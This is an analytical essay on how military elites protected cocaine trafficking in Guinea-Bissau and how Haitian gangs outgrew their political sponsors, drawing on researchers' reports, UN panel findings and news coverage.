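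Three groups took part in the trade. Latin American traffickers, most of them Colombian, supplied the cocaine and wanted a stopping place on the way to Europe. A handful of businessmen, whom Shaw calls entrepreneurs, had met traffickers while living abroad and knew the politicians at home, so they could introduce the two sides and handle logistics. The politicians and military officers took money to keep the route safe, and soldiers guarded the cargo. Bissau's leaders already had an army, so they didn't need to sponsor gangs outside the state as Haitian politicians did.

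This arrangement needed very few people, which Bird explains by comparing cocaine with other illegal goods. Illegal loggers in Guinea-Bissau bribe village leaders because they cannot cut timber and haul it across the countryside without local consent. Moving cocaine through the country takes only a beach or an airstrip, a warehouse, some trucks and the support of the right commanders. Cocaine does not spoil, so it can be stored until the onward route is clear, and a single load is valuable enough to interest a general. The profits can therefore stay within a small circle at the top, while everyone else gets a T-shirt or a little cash at election time.

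It also explains why Bissau was never like Medellín, where Escobar threatened officials as well as bribing them. One local activist told Bird that the state had no rival in selling protection in Bissau. The violence there consisted mostly of coups and assassinations among the people who shared the money.

### Vieira's return

In exile Vieira renewed his friendship with Lansana Conté, the president of neighbouring Guinea. Shaw believes that men in Conté's circle introduced Vieira to Colombian traffickers, though he could not establish exactly what Vieira and Conté agreed. For a political comeback, Vieira needed money and the support of the army, which had overthrown him. In October 2004 soldiers revolting over pay killed the armed forces chief, and General Batista Tagme Na Waie took his place. Tagme had fought against Vieira in the civil war, but several of Shaw's informants said drug money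 had bought his support. Vieira won the presidential election of July 2005 after an expensive campaign.

Over the following months residents noticed Latin Americans in town and Hummers on the streets, and Vieira had a Hummer too. Late in 2005 a fisherman near the village of Quinhamel pulled packages of white powder out of the sea and used it first as seasoning and then as fertiliser. Three men flew in and, with a military escort, tried to buy it back. The Judicial Police, the small force responsible for serious crime, arrested them and seized €700,000, but the men went free a few days later, apparently because the presidency had intervened.

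Later cases were similar. In 2006 the police seized 674 kilograms of cocaine after a shoot-out and put it in a safe at the finance ministry. A treasury official told a UN news agency that soldiers came and insisted on counting the cocaine, and that nobody saw it again. The government claimed to have destroyed it. In July 2008 soldiers kept police and customs officers away from an executive jet at Bissau's airport and allegedly unloaded about 500 kilograms of cocaine from it.

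In August 2007, police arrested two Colombians at a warehouse. A whiteboard in the office showed connections between members of parliament, the head of the army, the president of the Supreme Court and several presidential advisers, along with what seems to have been a rough record of payments. In one corner, arrows joined four stick figures. Shaw identifies them as Vieira, Tagme, the defence minister Hélder Proença and the interior minister Baciro Dabó, and connects a fifth man to them, the navy chief José Américo Bubo Na Tchuto. A prosecutor then granted the Colombians bail of €95,000, paid from money the police had seized from them. The police refused to release the two men until the prime minister intervened, and they left the country at once.

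The board is better evidence than gossip, because traffickers keeping track of their own spending had no obvious reason to accuse anyone falsely. But it does not prove that everyone listed took money, since a sum beside a name could be a payment that was only planned or one that a middleman kept.

### The killings of 2009

Tagme survived an attack in January 2009, when soldiers assigned to the presidential palace fired on his car. Less than two months later a bomb under the stairs of the military headquarters killed him. Soldiers loyal to Tagme went to the president's house, beat Vieira and killed him. Within four months gunmen had also killed the other two men represented by the stick figures: Dabó, who was about to start campaigning for the presidency, and Proença.

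Revenge adequately explains Vieira's death, since the army's spokesman publicly blamed him for the bomb that killed Tagme. It is less clear who planted the bomb. Several people told Shaw that it was too sophisticated for the country's own soldiers and that Latin American traffickers were responsible. They said the traffickers killed Tagme because he and Vieira were trying to take over the trade instead of collecting a fee. Shaw finds the story plausible but says nobody could corroborate it.

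Bird gives more importance to a shortage of money. In her account, the trade in large consignments peaked in 2007 and then collapsed because soldiers had begun stealing from the Colombians, who moved their business to neighbouring countries. With less to share, members of the elite turned on one another. The jet of July 2008 suggests that the collapse was less sudden, though one aircraft could easily be an exception. Neither explanation has to be complete. Vieira and Tagme had fought on opposite sides of a civil war ten years earlier, and alliances like theirs had ended in bloodshed in Guinea-Bissau before the cocaine trade began there.

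### The "cocaine coup" of 2012

After Vieira, the officers faced weak civilian leaders. Na Tchuto had fled to Gambia after a failed coup in 2008. He came back in December 2009 disguised as a fisherman, took refuge in the UN building and spent hours there on the telephone, apparently to the deputy armed forces chief, General António Indjai. On 1 April 2010 soldiers came to collect him. The same day they put the prime minister, Carlos Gomes Júnior, under house arrest, and Indjai replaced his superior. Crowds demanded Gomes's release and the soldiers let him return to office, but from then on he governed only as long as they allowed it. American diplomats had already reported a local debate about whether he was the army's hostage or its accomplice, and had concluded that he was a bit of both. The European Union withdrew a mission that had been trying to shrink and retrain the armed forces, which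 left fewer foreigners watching them.

By the end of 2011 the government had a list of 200 officers to retire, and Angola had sent 270 military advisers to help with the reform. In March 2012 Gomes won just under half of the vote in the first round of a presidential election. His opponent refused to take part in the runoff. In April, before the runoff could be held, the army seized power, citing the presence of Angolan troops.

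Commentators called this the cocaine coup. Bird describes competition for the cocaine market as its clear motive in one passage, but as only an important contributing factor in another. Shaw similarly thinks control of trafficking was at least one of the reasons. Ben Hammou (2025), in *Guinea-Bissau Coup*, instead places the 2012 coup in a series of military takeovers at moments of electoral uncertainty, beginning in 2003. The army's stated reason also had some basis, because a foreign force attached to a plan to retire officers did threaten them.

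These motives are hard to separate, because an officer who retired would lose his salary, his soldiers and his place in any protection business. Shaw's informants reported that trafficking increased after the coup, with aircraft landing on a main road and on an airstrip that Indjai controlled. The officers may have staged the coup for cocaine, but they may also have had other reasons and then found nobody left to stop them, so the evidence is too weak to justify the nickname.

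### The American operation of 2013

Agents of the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) posed as representatives of the FARC, then Colombia's main guerrilla army, and offered Guinea-Bissau's commanders a deal. Indjai would supply weapons, and the guerrillas would store cocaine in the country and ship it onwards. According to prosecutors, Na Tchuto told the agents that the months after the coup were a very good time for such business. In April 2013 he sailed into international waters to collect a payment, and the Americans arrested him there. Indjai, the main target, stayed on shore. Some officers said he had become suspicious, and others said his staff thought him too senior to go out to sea for money.

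Trafficking stopped almost at once, at least for a while. The arrest embarrassed the UN mission in Bissau, whose new head, José Ramos-Horta, had been playing down the drug problem. He thought others had exaggerated it, and he could hardly negotiate with the country's leaders while calling them criminals. Fear of arrest also helped persuade Indjai to allow the 2014 election. The new government dismissed him that September, but only after the American ambassador had promised that the United States would not arrest him as long as he stayed in Guinea-Bissau. Like the Medellín traffickers, he had much less to fear from his own country's courts than from American ones.

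### Why the soldiers did better as guards than as traders

Protecting cocaine suited the officers because they already controlled the airport, the roads and much of the coast, and the customers came to them. Shaw argues that people who sell protection tend to move into the business they protect, because it pays better and their fees can fund the move. The officers around Indjai tried this after 2010. In another part of the DEA operation, two emissaries went to Colombia, agreed to buy cocaine at €14,000 a kilogram and explained that Indjai would take 13% of each load instead of cash for letting shipments pass, and that his own network would sell it.

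On a one-tonne load, 13% is 130 kilograms, worth about €1.8 million at the price they had just agreed. But to sell it the network had to find buyers abroad, and it could not tell a real trafficker from an American agent. The officers lacked the entrepreneurs' years of experience among traffickers, and they had pushed aside the civilians who used to be their intermediaries with the outside world. Under Vieira, an elected president, the police still arrested traffickers, so it was difficult to say how far the state was involved. After the coup, the military clique in charge had few friends abroad and was an easy target.

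Theft was the other way to ruin the business. A protector whom no court can restrain may steal the whole load, and he will settle for his fee only if he expects to earn enough from later ones. Suppose that a commander guards one-tonne loads on the terms above. Each fee is worth €1.82 million and a whole load €14 million. If he steals a load and the traffickers never come back, he loses the fee for that load and all later ones, so he does better by staying honest only if he expects at least eight shipments, including the current one. If he has to sell the stolen load quickly at half price, the threshold falls to four. The example is invented and leaves out revenge, but it shows why a protector who may soon be dead or in exile is less reliable, and commanders in Bissau did not usually last long.

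Shaw thinks the officers made their decisive mistake in 2012 and 2013, when they tried to become traders, while Bird points to an earlier one in 2007, when they began to steal. She also doubts that the network as a whole ever collapsed. Some of the trade moved to Guinea and Sierra Leone after the American operation, but it had already been shrinking. As well as losing its hold on the cocaine trade, the army was short of money because foreign donors had cut off aid over the coup and the price of cashew nuts fell in 2013. Its leaders therefore gave officers logging concessions in place of pay. In 2014 Guinea-Bissau exported 98,000 tonnes of timber to China, or about 255,000 trees.

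### Was it a narco-state?

By the late 2000s, according to GI-TOC's *A murder and a shooting* (2025), the press was calling Guinea-Bissau Africa's first narco-state, reportedly quoting the UN's drugs office. Shaw gives two reasons for rejecting the label, which implies that drug money captured the country's institutions.

He argues first that there was little state to capture. Even before the cocaine arrived, the country's policemen, customs officers and magistrates held those titles but did not regularly do the jobs. He also argues that the money reached few people. Drug barons who subvert a state have to pay people at many levels of it, whereas in Guinea-Bissau a few leaders and their immediate supporters kept nearly everything. His best example is the Judicial Police, who never had more than 15 officers and often lacked money for fuel, but kept arresting traffickers whom their superiors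 then released. Those arrests would be hard to explain if the traffickers had bought the police.

Bird agrees that the label is unfair to a population that gets almost nothing from the trade. But she thinks that talk of weak institutions leaves out how good the state was at protecting cocaine. It could not provide services or police its territory, yet it could close off an airport, guard a convoy and get a prisoner released. She says the state had a high degree of control over illegal markets. In a classification of protection systems that she borrows from Shaw's later work, that much control corresponds to a "criminal state". She and Shaw disagree less about what officials did than about whether to call Guinea-Bissau a state run by drugs.

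UN and American officials did not settle the question either. The UN's drugs office raised the alarm, but the Secretary-General's report in mid-2011, less than a year before the coup, opened with "positive developments" in the country's stability. The Americans used sanctions and indictments against particular people, which did not require them to reach a judgment about the whole state.

More recent work makes the case for capture look stronger. In *Cocaine markets in West Africa*, Bird, Madueke and Kane (2026) describe drug money reaching police, customs and border officers across the region, and then their superiors, until postings on trafficking routes become sought after. They cite an estimate that half of all protection payments go to maintaining networks of political supporters. These findings cover West Africa as a whole, so they do not refute what Shaw found in Bissau before 2014.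 But Bird also reports that after 2014, as the army's control weakened, people inside the criminal justice system joined the network. If she is right, the money reached further into the state in the 2010s than it had under Vieira.

Guinea-Bissau's government was probably corrupt before the drug money arrived. The same elite had sold weapons earlier, and sold timber when cocaine ran short. Cocaine made public office much more valuable to the people fighting over it. Containment still failed, because criminals can run an institution without having captured it from outside. When soldiers kept the police away from an aircraft so that others could unload it, the army was working for the drug trade, regardless of who had corrupted the army.

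### Quiet years and large seizures

The 2014 election made José Mário Vaz president and brought in a reform-minded prime minister, Domingos Simões Pereira. Vaz's party split, Pereira lost his post in 2015, and the government barely functioned for years. But the army stayed out of politics for six years, which it had never done before. Police also found hardly any cocaine between 2015 and 2018, and many people concluded that the traffickers had gone elsewhere.

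Then in March 2019 the Judicial Police found 789 kilograms in the floor of a lorry, and in September they seized another 1,869 kilograms. Bird infers that the trade had probably continued without interference all along. Bird and colleagues, looking at the whole region, are slightly more cautious and say that the flow may have been smaller in those years. The police found the lorry on the eve of a parliamentary election, and people in Bissau widely assumed that the cocaine was meant to pay for somebody's campaign. A magistrate had reportedly tried to make the police release the lorry before they searched it.

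Umaro Sissoco Embaló became president in February 2020, after a disputed election and with soldiers occupying government buildings. He said he had ended Guinea-Bissau's role as a cocaine hub. Seizures fell to about 7 kilograms in 2020 and 10 in 2021. Bird thinks this was because the police were no longer free to look for cocaine, and a former justice minister said trafficking had surged since early 2020. A seizure in Senegalese waters off Dakar in October 2021 also suggested that trafficking continued. The vessel was carrying 2,026 kilograms of cocaine that investigators believed was bound for Guinea-Bissau.

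That same month the Judicial Police seized 5 kilograms of cocaine while investigating a kidnapping. It was their only cocaine seizure in the first two and a half years of Embaló's presidency. Investigators concluded that the two victims had been tortured over the theft of about 980 kilograms of cocaine and €170,000, and their suspects included an army officer. Prosecutors dropped most of the charges the police had recommended. The court gave two defendants suspended sentences and acquitted the other eight, including the officer.

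Low seizures are weak evidence because they could mean either that there is little or no cocaine to find or that someone is protecting it. Bird and colleagues add that large seizures tend to come when political upheaval has damaged the protection. This is plausible, but it means that both large and small seizures can be counted as evidence of a protected trade. The theory that the trade is protected therefore needs other evidence, such as prices, witnesses or the traffickers' own messages.

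### What the courts have established

Politicians in Bissau now routinely accuse their opponents of drug trafficking. In February 2022, armed men attacked the government palace and eleven people died. Embaló said that some of those involved were under investigation for trafficking, and the authorities arrested Na Tchuto. Many local politicians and activists doubted that it was a real coup attempt. Sources close to the investigation told Bird that the attackers were Casamance rebels, which would suggest that their motive had more to do with Embaló's support for Senegal against the separatists than with cocaine.

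Few accusations have reached a verdict that still stands.

| Person | Accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bubo Na Tchuto, former navy chief, and two associates | Conspiring to traffic drugs in the DEA operation | All three pleaded guilty in New York; sentences of four to six and a half years |
| António Indjai, former armed forces chief | Taking part in the same conspiracy | US indictment, arrest warrant and sanctions, but no trial |
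| Braima Seidi Bá, businessman | Importing the cocaine that police seized in September 2019 | Convicted in his absence in 2020; the Supreme Court cleared him in 2022 |
| Malam Bacai Sanhá Júnior, a former president's son | Taking part in an international heroin scheme | US prison sentence in March 2024 |
| João Bernardo Vieira, former president | Leading the protection network after 2005 | Killed in 2009; no trial |

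The DEA invented the guerrillas in its sting, so the guilty pleas show that a former head of the navy and his associates were willing to traffic drugs, but not who moved the cocaine of 2005 to 2008. The evidence for that period is Shaw's interviews, the whiteboard and a series of seizures that officials undid. Together they make it very likely that the trade was protected, but each person's part in it remains uncertain.

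Bird and colleagues call the judgment that cleared Bá highly contentious and say it rested largely on procedural grounds. By then the Supreme Court had a president close to Embaló, which is a reason to doubt the court's independence but does not establish that Bá was guilty. Embaló refused in August 2021 to extradite Indjai to the United States, as AFP reported in *Global drug trade fuels instability in coup-hit G/Bissau* (2025), carried by Vanguard.

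### The renewed boom

In September 2024, under President Embaló, the authorities in Bissau seized 2.63 tonnes of cocaine from a private aircraft at the international airport. The aircraft had reportedly come from Venezuela, whose government denies this, and its original destination was Mali.

By August 2025 GI-TOC was describing the cocaine market as booming again and arguably more profitable than ever. Its researchers admit such profits are hard to measure. They rely on seizures, falling retail prices, construction in the capital and interviews with unnamed observers, some of whom had seen Colombians at the city's best hotel. Changes elsewhere also make growth plausible. Latin American cocaine production has reached record levels, and European police have been watching the direct routes more closely, which makes a stop in West Africa more attractive. Some analysts cited by Bird and colleagues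 think around 30% of Europe's cocaine came through the region in 2025.

That July, according to GI-TOC, a local trafficker stole perhaps 600 kilograms of cocaine from Colombian suppliers with help from members of the military, and one of the Colombians was shot in the leg. The wholesale price in Bissau fell from €10,000–16,000 a kilogram to €7,000 as the thief hurried to sell. At about the same time, fishermen found the body of Tano Bari, a member of the presidential guard. His brother had commanded the guard until Embaló dismissed him. Witnesses claimed to have seen the brother helping to unload cocaine from an aircraft in December 2023, but nobody has charged him. GI-TOC noted that the thefts of the 2000s had come before a wave of killings, and it predicted more upheaval as the November elections approached.

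### The coup of November 2025

The elections were troubled before voting began. Embaló dissolved parliament in December 2023 after armed clashes that he called an attempted coup, then postponed the legislative election due in November 2024. International IDEA's *Guinea-Bissau arrests senior officers over alleged foiled coup plot ahead of elections* (2025) reports that the authorities arrested several senior officers in October 2025 over another alleged plot. The main opposition party, the PAIGC, could not take part in the elections.

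The candidates spent heavily on convoys of expensive cars and video screens at rallies, though most officially had little money. Lucia Bird told the German broadcaster DW that cocaine money had funded this election, as it had earlier ones, and that traffickers had backed several candidates. This is best treated as unproven, which is how Bird and colleagues described it four months later in their report on the region, though they said there were indications of it.

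Guinea-Bissau voted on 23 November, and both Embaló and his main rival, Fernando Dias, claimed victory. The army took over on 26 November, a day before the results were due. In their first broadcast, the officers said they were stopping a plot by politicians and "a well-known drug lord", as quoted by Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign-policy magazine. Within two weeks they gave a different reason, the danger of an ethnic civil war, according to Africa Daily's *G.Bissau junta says coup leader barred from running for president*. The quick change makes the first claim seem doubtful, because a government that had uncovered a drug lord's plot would usually keep talking about it for longer.

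Many people thought that Embaló had arranged his own overthrow because he was losing. The new leader, General Horta N'Tam (also spelled Inta-a), had been army chief of staff and a close ally of Embaló. Africanews' *Guinea-Bissau soldiers announce Gen. Horta N'Ta as junta leader* (2025) reports that Dias called the coup a fabrication, though the Associated Press could not verify this. Goodluck Jonathan, a former Nigerian president who was in Bissau to observe the election, found it odd that Embaló was the first to announce his own removal, according to IntelliNews' *Who orchestrated*. This evidence is suspicious but circumstantial, and N'Tam could have abandoned the alliance when he saw a chance to govern.

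The simplest explanation for the army's intervention is the disputed election. Ben Hammou points out that the army had intervened before when an election left it unclear who would rule, and in November 2025 two men claimed to have won. GI-TOC correctly predicted upheaval, but anyone who knew the country's history and saw a disputed election coming could have made the same prediction without considering cocaine. Drug money may have raised the stakes, but nobody has shown that it motivated the soldiers.

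The junta promised to hand over power within a year. Its transition charter barred N'Tam and his prime minister from standing in the next elections and provided for an amnesty for those who carried out the coup. At the time, a law professor in Bissau urged caution about soldiers' statements on such deadlines. The junta set elections for 6 December 2026, but in October 2026 the prime minister said the country was not ready for them.

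On 26 November 2026, a year to the day after the coup, N'Tam postponed the presidential and legislative elections to 26 November 2028. The decree cites a lack of technical, material and financial means, the Associated Press, which saw the text, reported in *Guinea-Bissau's military junta postpones elections until 2028* (2026). If the army keeps to the new date, the transition will have lasted three years instead of the planned one. The junta had meanwhile pushed through constitutional changes that strengthen the presidency, despite opposition calls for a boycott, according to Africanews' *Guinea-Bissau delays elections for two years to 2028* (2026).

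## Haiti: how gangs outgrew their political sponsors

Haitian politicians and business owners hired armed men, mostly from gangs in the poor districts of Port-au-Prince. These men were outside the state, unlike those who sold protection in Guinea-Bissau. The gangs depended on their sponsors for money and guns until they found their own sources. By the end of 2023, the gangs controlled much of the capital. The state had no elected officials left and only about 4,000 police officers available for duty in the whole country.

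### Armed groups for hire

Haitian leaders used informal gunmen before any of today's gangs existed. After a failed military coup in 1958, President François Duvalier created a personal militia, the Tonton Macoutes, to offset the army. Parties and leaders have often kept such forces since then, according to GI-TOC's *Gangs of Haiti* (2022), which relies on anonymous Haitian researchers. An interim government dissolved the Macoutes in 1986 but never disarmed them, and they later re-emerged as vigilantes.

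President Jean-Bertrand Aristide made a similar mistake with the army. Soldiers had overthrown him in 1991, and after his return in 1994 he outlawed the armed forces, which formally ceased to exist in 1995. This left Haiti without the kind of army that staged Guinea-Bissau's coups. But Aristide did not properly disarm the soldiers, retrain them or settle their pensions, and some formed armed groups that opposed him for a decade. His young supporters in the slums organised groups called *baz* (bases) to defend their streets. Some became enforcers for his party and then increasingly acted in their own interests.

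The national police were now the state's main armed body. From 2004 to 2017, a UN peacekeeping mission partly made up for their weakness and intermittently fought gangs in the capital (Le Cour Grandmaison, Oliveira and Herbert, 2024, *A critical moment*). After the peacekeepers left, the police faced the gangs almost alone. President Jovenel Moïse, who took office in 2017, re-established the army, but it could do very little.

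Politicians hired gangs mainly to win elections and control the streets. Gang members handed out leaflets, bribed or threatened voters, broke up rivals' rallies and wrecked polling stations where the sponsor expected to lose. They also attacked or organised protests, depending on who was paying. Business owners paid gangs to protect their cargo and sometimes to sabotage competitors.

The *Final report* (2023) of the UN Panel of Experts on Haiti, whose investigators advise the Security Council on sanctions, names some of the sponsors. It accuses Michel Martelly, president from 2011 to 2016, of supplying several gangs with money or guns and of creating one, Base 257, which kept anti-government protesters out of the suburb of Pétion-Ville. It also describes a leading importer who used gang members to discourage customs officers from opening his containers. Many of the panel's sources are confidential,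 and its findings are not court judgments, but the findings fit a pattern other researchers describe.

Sponsors could also protect gangs from prosecution. The government appoints Haiti's prosecutors and can dismiss them at any time, so a gang leader with allies in government had little to fear from an arrest. In November 2018, during protests over the theft of money from a Venezuelan oil-loan programme called PetroCaribe, gangs killed 71 people in La Saline, an opposition stronghold in the capital. Haitian investigators concluded that three former officials had colluded with the killers. Many Haitians believed the massacre was a warning to the protesters.

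### An income of their own

The districts where politicians wanted votes lay beside the port, the main fuel terminal and the roads out of the city. A gang that controlled one of these districts for a sponsor could charge other people to pass through it.

Some gangs began making their own money while their sponsors were still protecting them. From 2014, Grand Ravine and 5 Segond, two gangs in southern Port-au-Prince, made a fortune from kidnapping and hijacking lorries with the support of members of parliament, according to GI-TOC. 5 Segond later became one of the strongest gangs in the country.

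Gangs need territory to kidnap for ransom. They must have houses where they can hold captives and a safe way of getting them there. A gang that seizes someone in a wealthy district may have to use roads controlled by other gangs, which charge a toll for each captive. Le Cour Grandmaison and colleagues found that gangs fought for control of the roads partly to avoid these tolls. Some released hostages remembered one group handing them over to another along the way.

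The UN counted 2,490 kidnapping victims in 2023, 83% more than in 2022. Its 2022 count was therefore about 1,360, whereas CARDH, a Haitian human rights centre, recorded 857 that year. Families often do not report kidnappings, so both counts are probably too low.

Road tolls brought in steadier money. At the most organised checkpoints, drivers who passed every day could get a card and pay once a week. Some checkpoints reportedly took $6,000 to $8,000 a day, which would be between $2 million and $3 million a year if they took that much every day. Around the port, businesses paid $5,000 to $20,000 a week for permission to operate, plus a percentage on each container. One businessman told the researchers that the gangs were sometimes cheaper than the police, who also expected payment.

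The gangs used some of this money to arm themselves. Ten years earlier, Le Cour Grandmaison and colleagues write, few gang members had semi-automatic weapons, and some had to share a handgun. Sponsors had gained some control over the gangs by supplying guns, but smuggling networks then created a black market where gangs with cash could buy assault rifles. Some gangs asked the businesses they extorted to pay in guns or ammunition. The gangs also hired former soldiers and police officers as instructors, and could offer each recruit his own weapon. Some gangs that had 50 or 100 active members when the peacekeepers were in Haiti grew to between 1,500 and 2,500.

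### The Varreux fuel blockades

The Varreux terminal, on the coast between La Saline and the slum of Cité Soleil, stores about 70% of Haiti's fuel. In 2020, nine gangs formed an alliance called G9 under Jimmy Chérizier, a former police officer known as "Barbecue". G9 controlled the streets around the terminal and blocked it in the second half of 2021 and again in the second half of 2022.

In 2021 its gunmen held up fuel distribution for weeks and caused shortages across the country. They demanded the resignation of Ariel Henry, who had become prime minister after assassins killed Moïse that July.

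The second blockade began in September 2022, after Henry's government raised fuel prices. G9 dug trenches and put up barricades around the terminal. HaitiLibre's *«Barbecue» blocks the Varreux Terminal and defeats the PM* (2022) dated the shutdown to Monday 19 September, while other reports put it in the middle of the month. According to canada-haiti.ca's *The Battle for the Varreux Terminal*, an account sympathetic to G9, the gang wanted Henry to reverse the price rise or resign.

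Petrol stations closed, and many businesses closed for lack of fuel. Food, medicine and bottled water became harder to deliver, and the disruption to water deliveries contributed to a cholera outbreak, according to Military Periscope's *Police Operation Retakes Vital Fuel Terminal, Ends Standoff* (2022). Henry asked for a foreign force, and on 21 October the Security Council imposed sanctions on Chérizier.

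On 2 November a police anti-gang unit attacked with newly bought armoured vehicles, and the next day officials said the unit had taken the terminal. On 6 November Chérizier announced that he was lifting the blockade. Two days later lorries filled up under police guard for the first time in nearly two months, according to the Associated Press's *Key fuel depot in Haiti reopens for first time since September* (2022). The government planned to reopen petrol stations on 12 November.

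Accounts differ on how the blockade ended. The police claimed a victory, but International IDEA's *Haiti* (2022) attributes the outcome to negotiations between Henry's government and Chérizier. Both could be right, since the police may have taken the terminal and still needed Chérizier's promise that nobody would shoot at the tankers. If so, the state could not operate the terminal without the gang's consent, even after capturing it.

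Henry stayed in office, so G9 did not get the resignation it had demanded. The blockade's purpose was similar to that of Colombia's violent lobbying. But Escobar had to keep planting bombs and taking hostages to put pressure on the government, while G9 could cut off most of the country's fuel by holding a few streets.

### What the sponsors could no longer withhold

The blockades do not prove that G9 had broken away from its sponsors. The alliance had links to the Haitian Tèt Kale Party (PHTK), the party of Martelly and Moïse, and Moïse allegedly let G9 grow by not punishing its attacks on opposition districts. Henry did not have the same ties to the party, and by 2023 the UN panel was listing PHTK among the opposition. A blockade against Henry could therefore have suited G9's old sponsors. G9 may also have had support within the security forces. ACLED (2022), a project that records political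 violence, reports that human rights groups accused state forces of giving the alliance armoured vehicles.

The Gran Grif gang in Artibonite, a farming region north of the capital, is a clearer example of a sponsor losing control. According to the UN panel, Prophane Victor armed young men there to help him win a seat in parliament in 2016, and they later formed the gang. He supported it until 2020, when they fell out over promises he had not kept. Victor then backed rival gangs and self-defence groups, but Gran Grif still grew into the largest gang in the region. In January 2023 it attacked a police station and killed six officers.

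A sponsor can punish a disobedient gang by withholding money or guns, or by letting the police arrest its leaders. By 2022 the stronger gangs could replace a sponsor's money with ransoms and tolls, and they could get guns from smugglers. They also had much less need for protection from arrest, because the police could no longer enter some districts and the courts convicted almost nobody.

Sponsors also had less reason to pay. Haiti had held no elections since 2016, so politicians had no votes to buy. The UN panel thinks sanctions by Canada and the United States, which froze the assets of prominent Haitians and banned them from travelling, made some sponsors more cautious. The gangs may therefore have seemed independent partly because their sponsors needed them less for a time. The panel warned that the old relationships could quickly resume.

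Researchers disagree about how independent the gangs had become. Le Cour Grandmaison and colleagues describe a more equal relationship, in which gangs could fund themselves and put pressure on politicians. One Haitian entrepreneur told them that people like him had fed a lion that then escaped from its cage. GI-TOC had published that study, but in 2024 it still called the gangs "proxies and political tools" and said their own income had not freed them from political allegiances. GI-TOC's *Brokers and patrons* (2026) describes gang leaders as brokers who want to control the flow of resources between the state, businesses and the people in their territory.

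I find the brokers account the most convincing because it explains why gangs would fight a government without wanting to replace it. It is also compatible with the claim that the gangs had outgrown their sponsors, since a politician could still hire a gang in 2023 but had far fewer ways to make it stop.

### No president, no parliament, too few police

The Haitian state was failing before Moïse's death. The government did not hold the elections due in 2019. Moïse dissolved parliament and tried to rule by decree. Foreign mercenaries killed him at home on 7 July 2021, which left nobody with a clear right to govern. GI-TOC does not attribute the murder to a Haitian gang, so it is not an example of gangs removing a president.

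Moïse had appointed Henry as prime minister two days earlier, and Henry had not yet completed the legal steps to take office. Several others claimed power. A group of foreign representatives settled the dispute by backing Henry (Da Rin 2024, *Will a New Government Halt Haiti's Nosedive?*). Henry promised elections in 2022, postponed them, then signed an agreement to hold them in 2023 but again held none. When the last senators' terms expired in January 2023, Haiti had no elected officials at any level.

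In 2022 gunmen ransacked the main trial court in Port-au-Prince, and a year later the 5 Segond gang still controlled it. Only 1,892 of Haiti's 11,816 prisoners, about 16%, had been convicted.

Official figures also overstated the strength of the police. In June 2023 the force officially had 14,087 officers, including firefighters and the coastguard. The UN panel estimated that about 4,000 were available, after allowing for bodyguards and officers who had left their posts. Le Cour Grandmaison and colleagues estimated that about 3,300 were available for patrol. On either estimate, two of the largest gangs together might have had as many members as the country had officers on duty.

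More than 900 police officers left Haiti in 2023, many through American and Canadian migration programmes, according to sources in the force. They made up between 6% and 7% of its official strength. The police academy trained no recruits for more than a year, and gangs killed dozens of officers. Some who remained stopped wearing their uniforms or stayed at home because of threats. The coastguard had fewer than 200 members and one working vessel, so gangs could move men and guns across the bay of Port-au-Prince almost freely.

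Smuggled guns are hard to count because many small networks bring them in a few at a time. The UN panel traced supplies from the United States and the Dominican Republic and judged that the gangs had more firepower than the police. It had stronger evidence for this than any national count of guns would be, because police officers faced those weapons in the street.

### G9 against G-Pèp

G9's rivals responded by forming their own alliance, G-Pèp. Its founder was Gabriel Jean-Pierre, a gang leader in Cité Soleil known as "Ti Gabriel". G-Pèp had looser links to opposition parties and, some say, to a wealthy businessman. Small gangs joined one side or the other for protection and because a well-known name helped them recruit.

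Violence between gangs rose by 79% from 2021 to 2022 and killed more than 500 people in 2022, according to ACLED. The gangs fought mostly over districts and roads that produced income. They emptied whole streets to create buffer zones, then dug trenches and built walls. On 7 April 2023 snipers from Brooklyn, a G-Pèp district of Cité Soleil, killed several members of a G9 gang. The next day G9 snipers fired on residents leaving Brooklyn and killed 72 of them. In November the death of Iskar Andrice, a G9 leader, set off three days of fighting that killed at least 166 people.

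The war increased the gangs' need for money, men and weapons, but it also made them less dangerous to the government, because they spent much of their strength fighting each other. Leaders on opposite sides still exchanged messages in WhatsApp groups, and in July 2023 a priest persuaded several of them to sign a peace pledge. In September the two alliances first announced a pact, Viv Ansanm, but it collapsed within days.

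Gang violence spread to more neighbourhoods throughout the war. In December 2022 the UN's humanitarian coordinator said gangs controlled 60% of the capital, LatinNews reported. By mid-2023 the UN panel's figure was 80%, but this included areas where gangs only had influence, so the area they controlled had not necessarily grown by 20 points. Either way, containment of the gangs' territory had already failed in parts of Port-au-Prince before they attacked the state together.

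### Bwa Kale

On 24 April 2023 police in Port-au-Prince arrested 14 members of a gang whose leader had died ten days earlier. A crowd took the prisoners from the police, lynched and burned them. Similar killings followed across the country, and people called the movement *Bwa Kale*, or "peeled wood". By July it had killed 479 alleged gang members, according to UN data, some of whom had nothing to do with gangs.

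Bwa Kale had no central leadership. Residents put barriers across their streets, kept watch at night and used WhatsApp to raise the alarm. Some police officers tolerated the groups or joined them off duty, because they lived in the same neighbourhoods.

The killings frightened the gangs for a time. The UN panel reports that fear of lynching discouraged recruits and weakened G-Pèp, whose leaders called for revenge but carried out less of it than they had promised. Kidnapping figures suggest that any effect was brief. CARDH recorded 362 kidnappings in the third quarter of 2023, 141% more than in the second, which implies about 150 between April and June. Bwa Kale was at its height in the second quarter, but police operations in those months may also have held kidnappings down.

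Vigilantes also put more guns into private hands. In four days that April, crowds killed around 150 alleged gang members, but police recovered only five rifles and three pistols. Self-defence groups can also turn into gangs. Two of the capital's established gangs, Baz Pilate and Ti Bois, started that way, and by 2023 some newer self-defence groups were accepting help from one gang to fight another.

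### The warnings and the response

Haiti's government first asked for outside help in 2021, more than two years before the attack of 2024, and asked again in October 2022, according to USIP, an American peace institute. That month, GI-TOC warned that gangs were challenging their role as politicians' subordinates and attacking police posts more often. In its *Conflict Watchlist 2023*, ACLED expected weak courts to let gangs keep thriving and thought elections might bring more violence.

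The *Investigative report on human rights abuses committed by gangs*, which covers Brooklyn in the second half of 2022, concluded that the police could not stop the gangs from expanding without more people and equipment. It urged other countries to consider sending a temporary force. In September 2023 the UN panel described gangs that were growing richer, better armed and more independent.

Foreign governments responded by giving the police training and equipment, and the Security Council imposed sanctions during the second Varreux blockade. But the UN arms embargo applied only to people on the sanctions list, and for more than a year Chérizier was the only person on it. The panel called the embargo ineffectual. The Council added more gang leaders to the list in December 2023.

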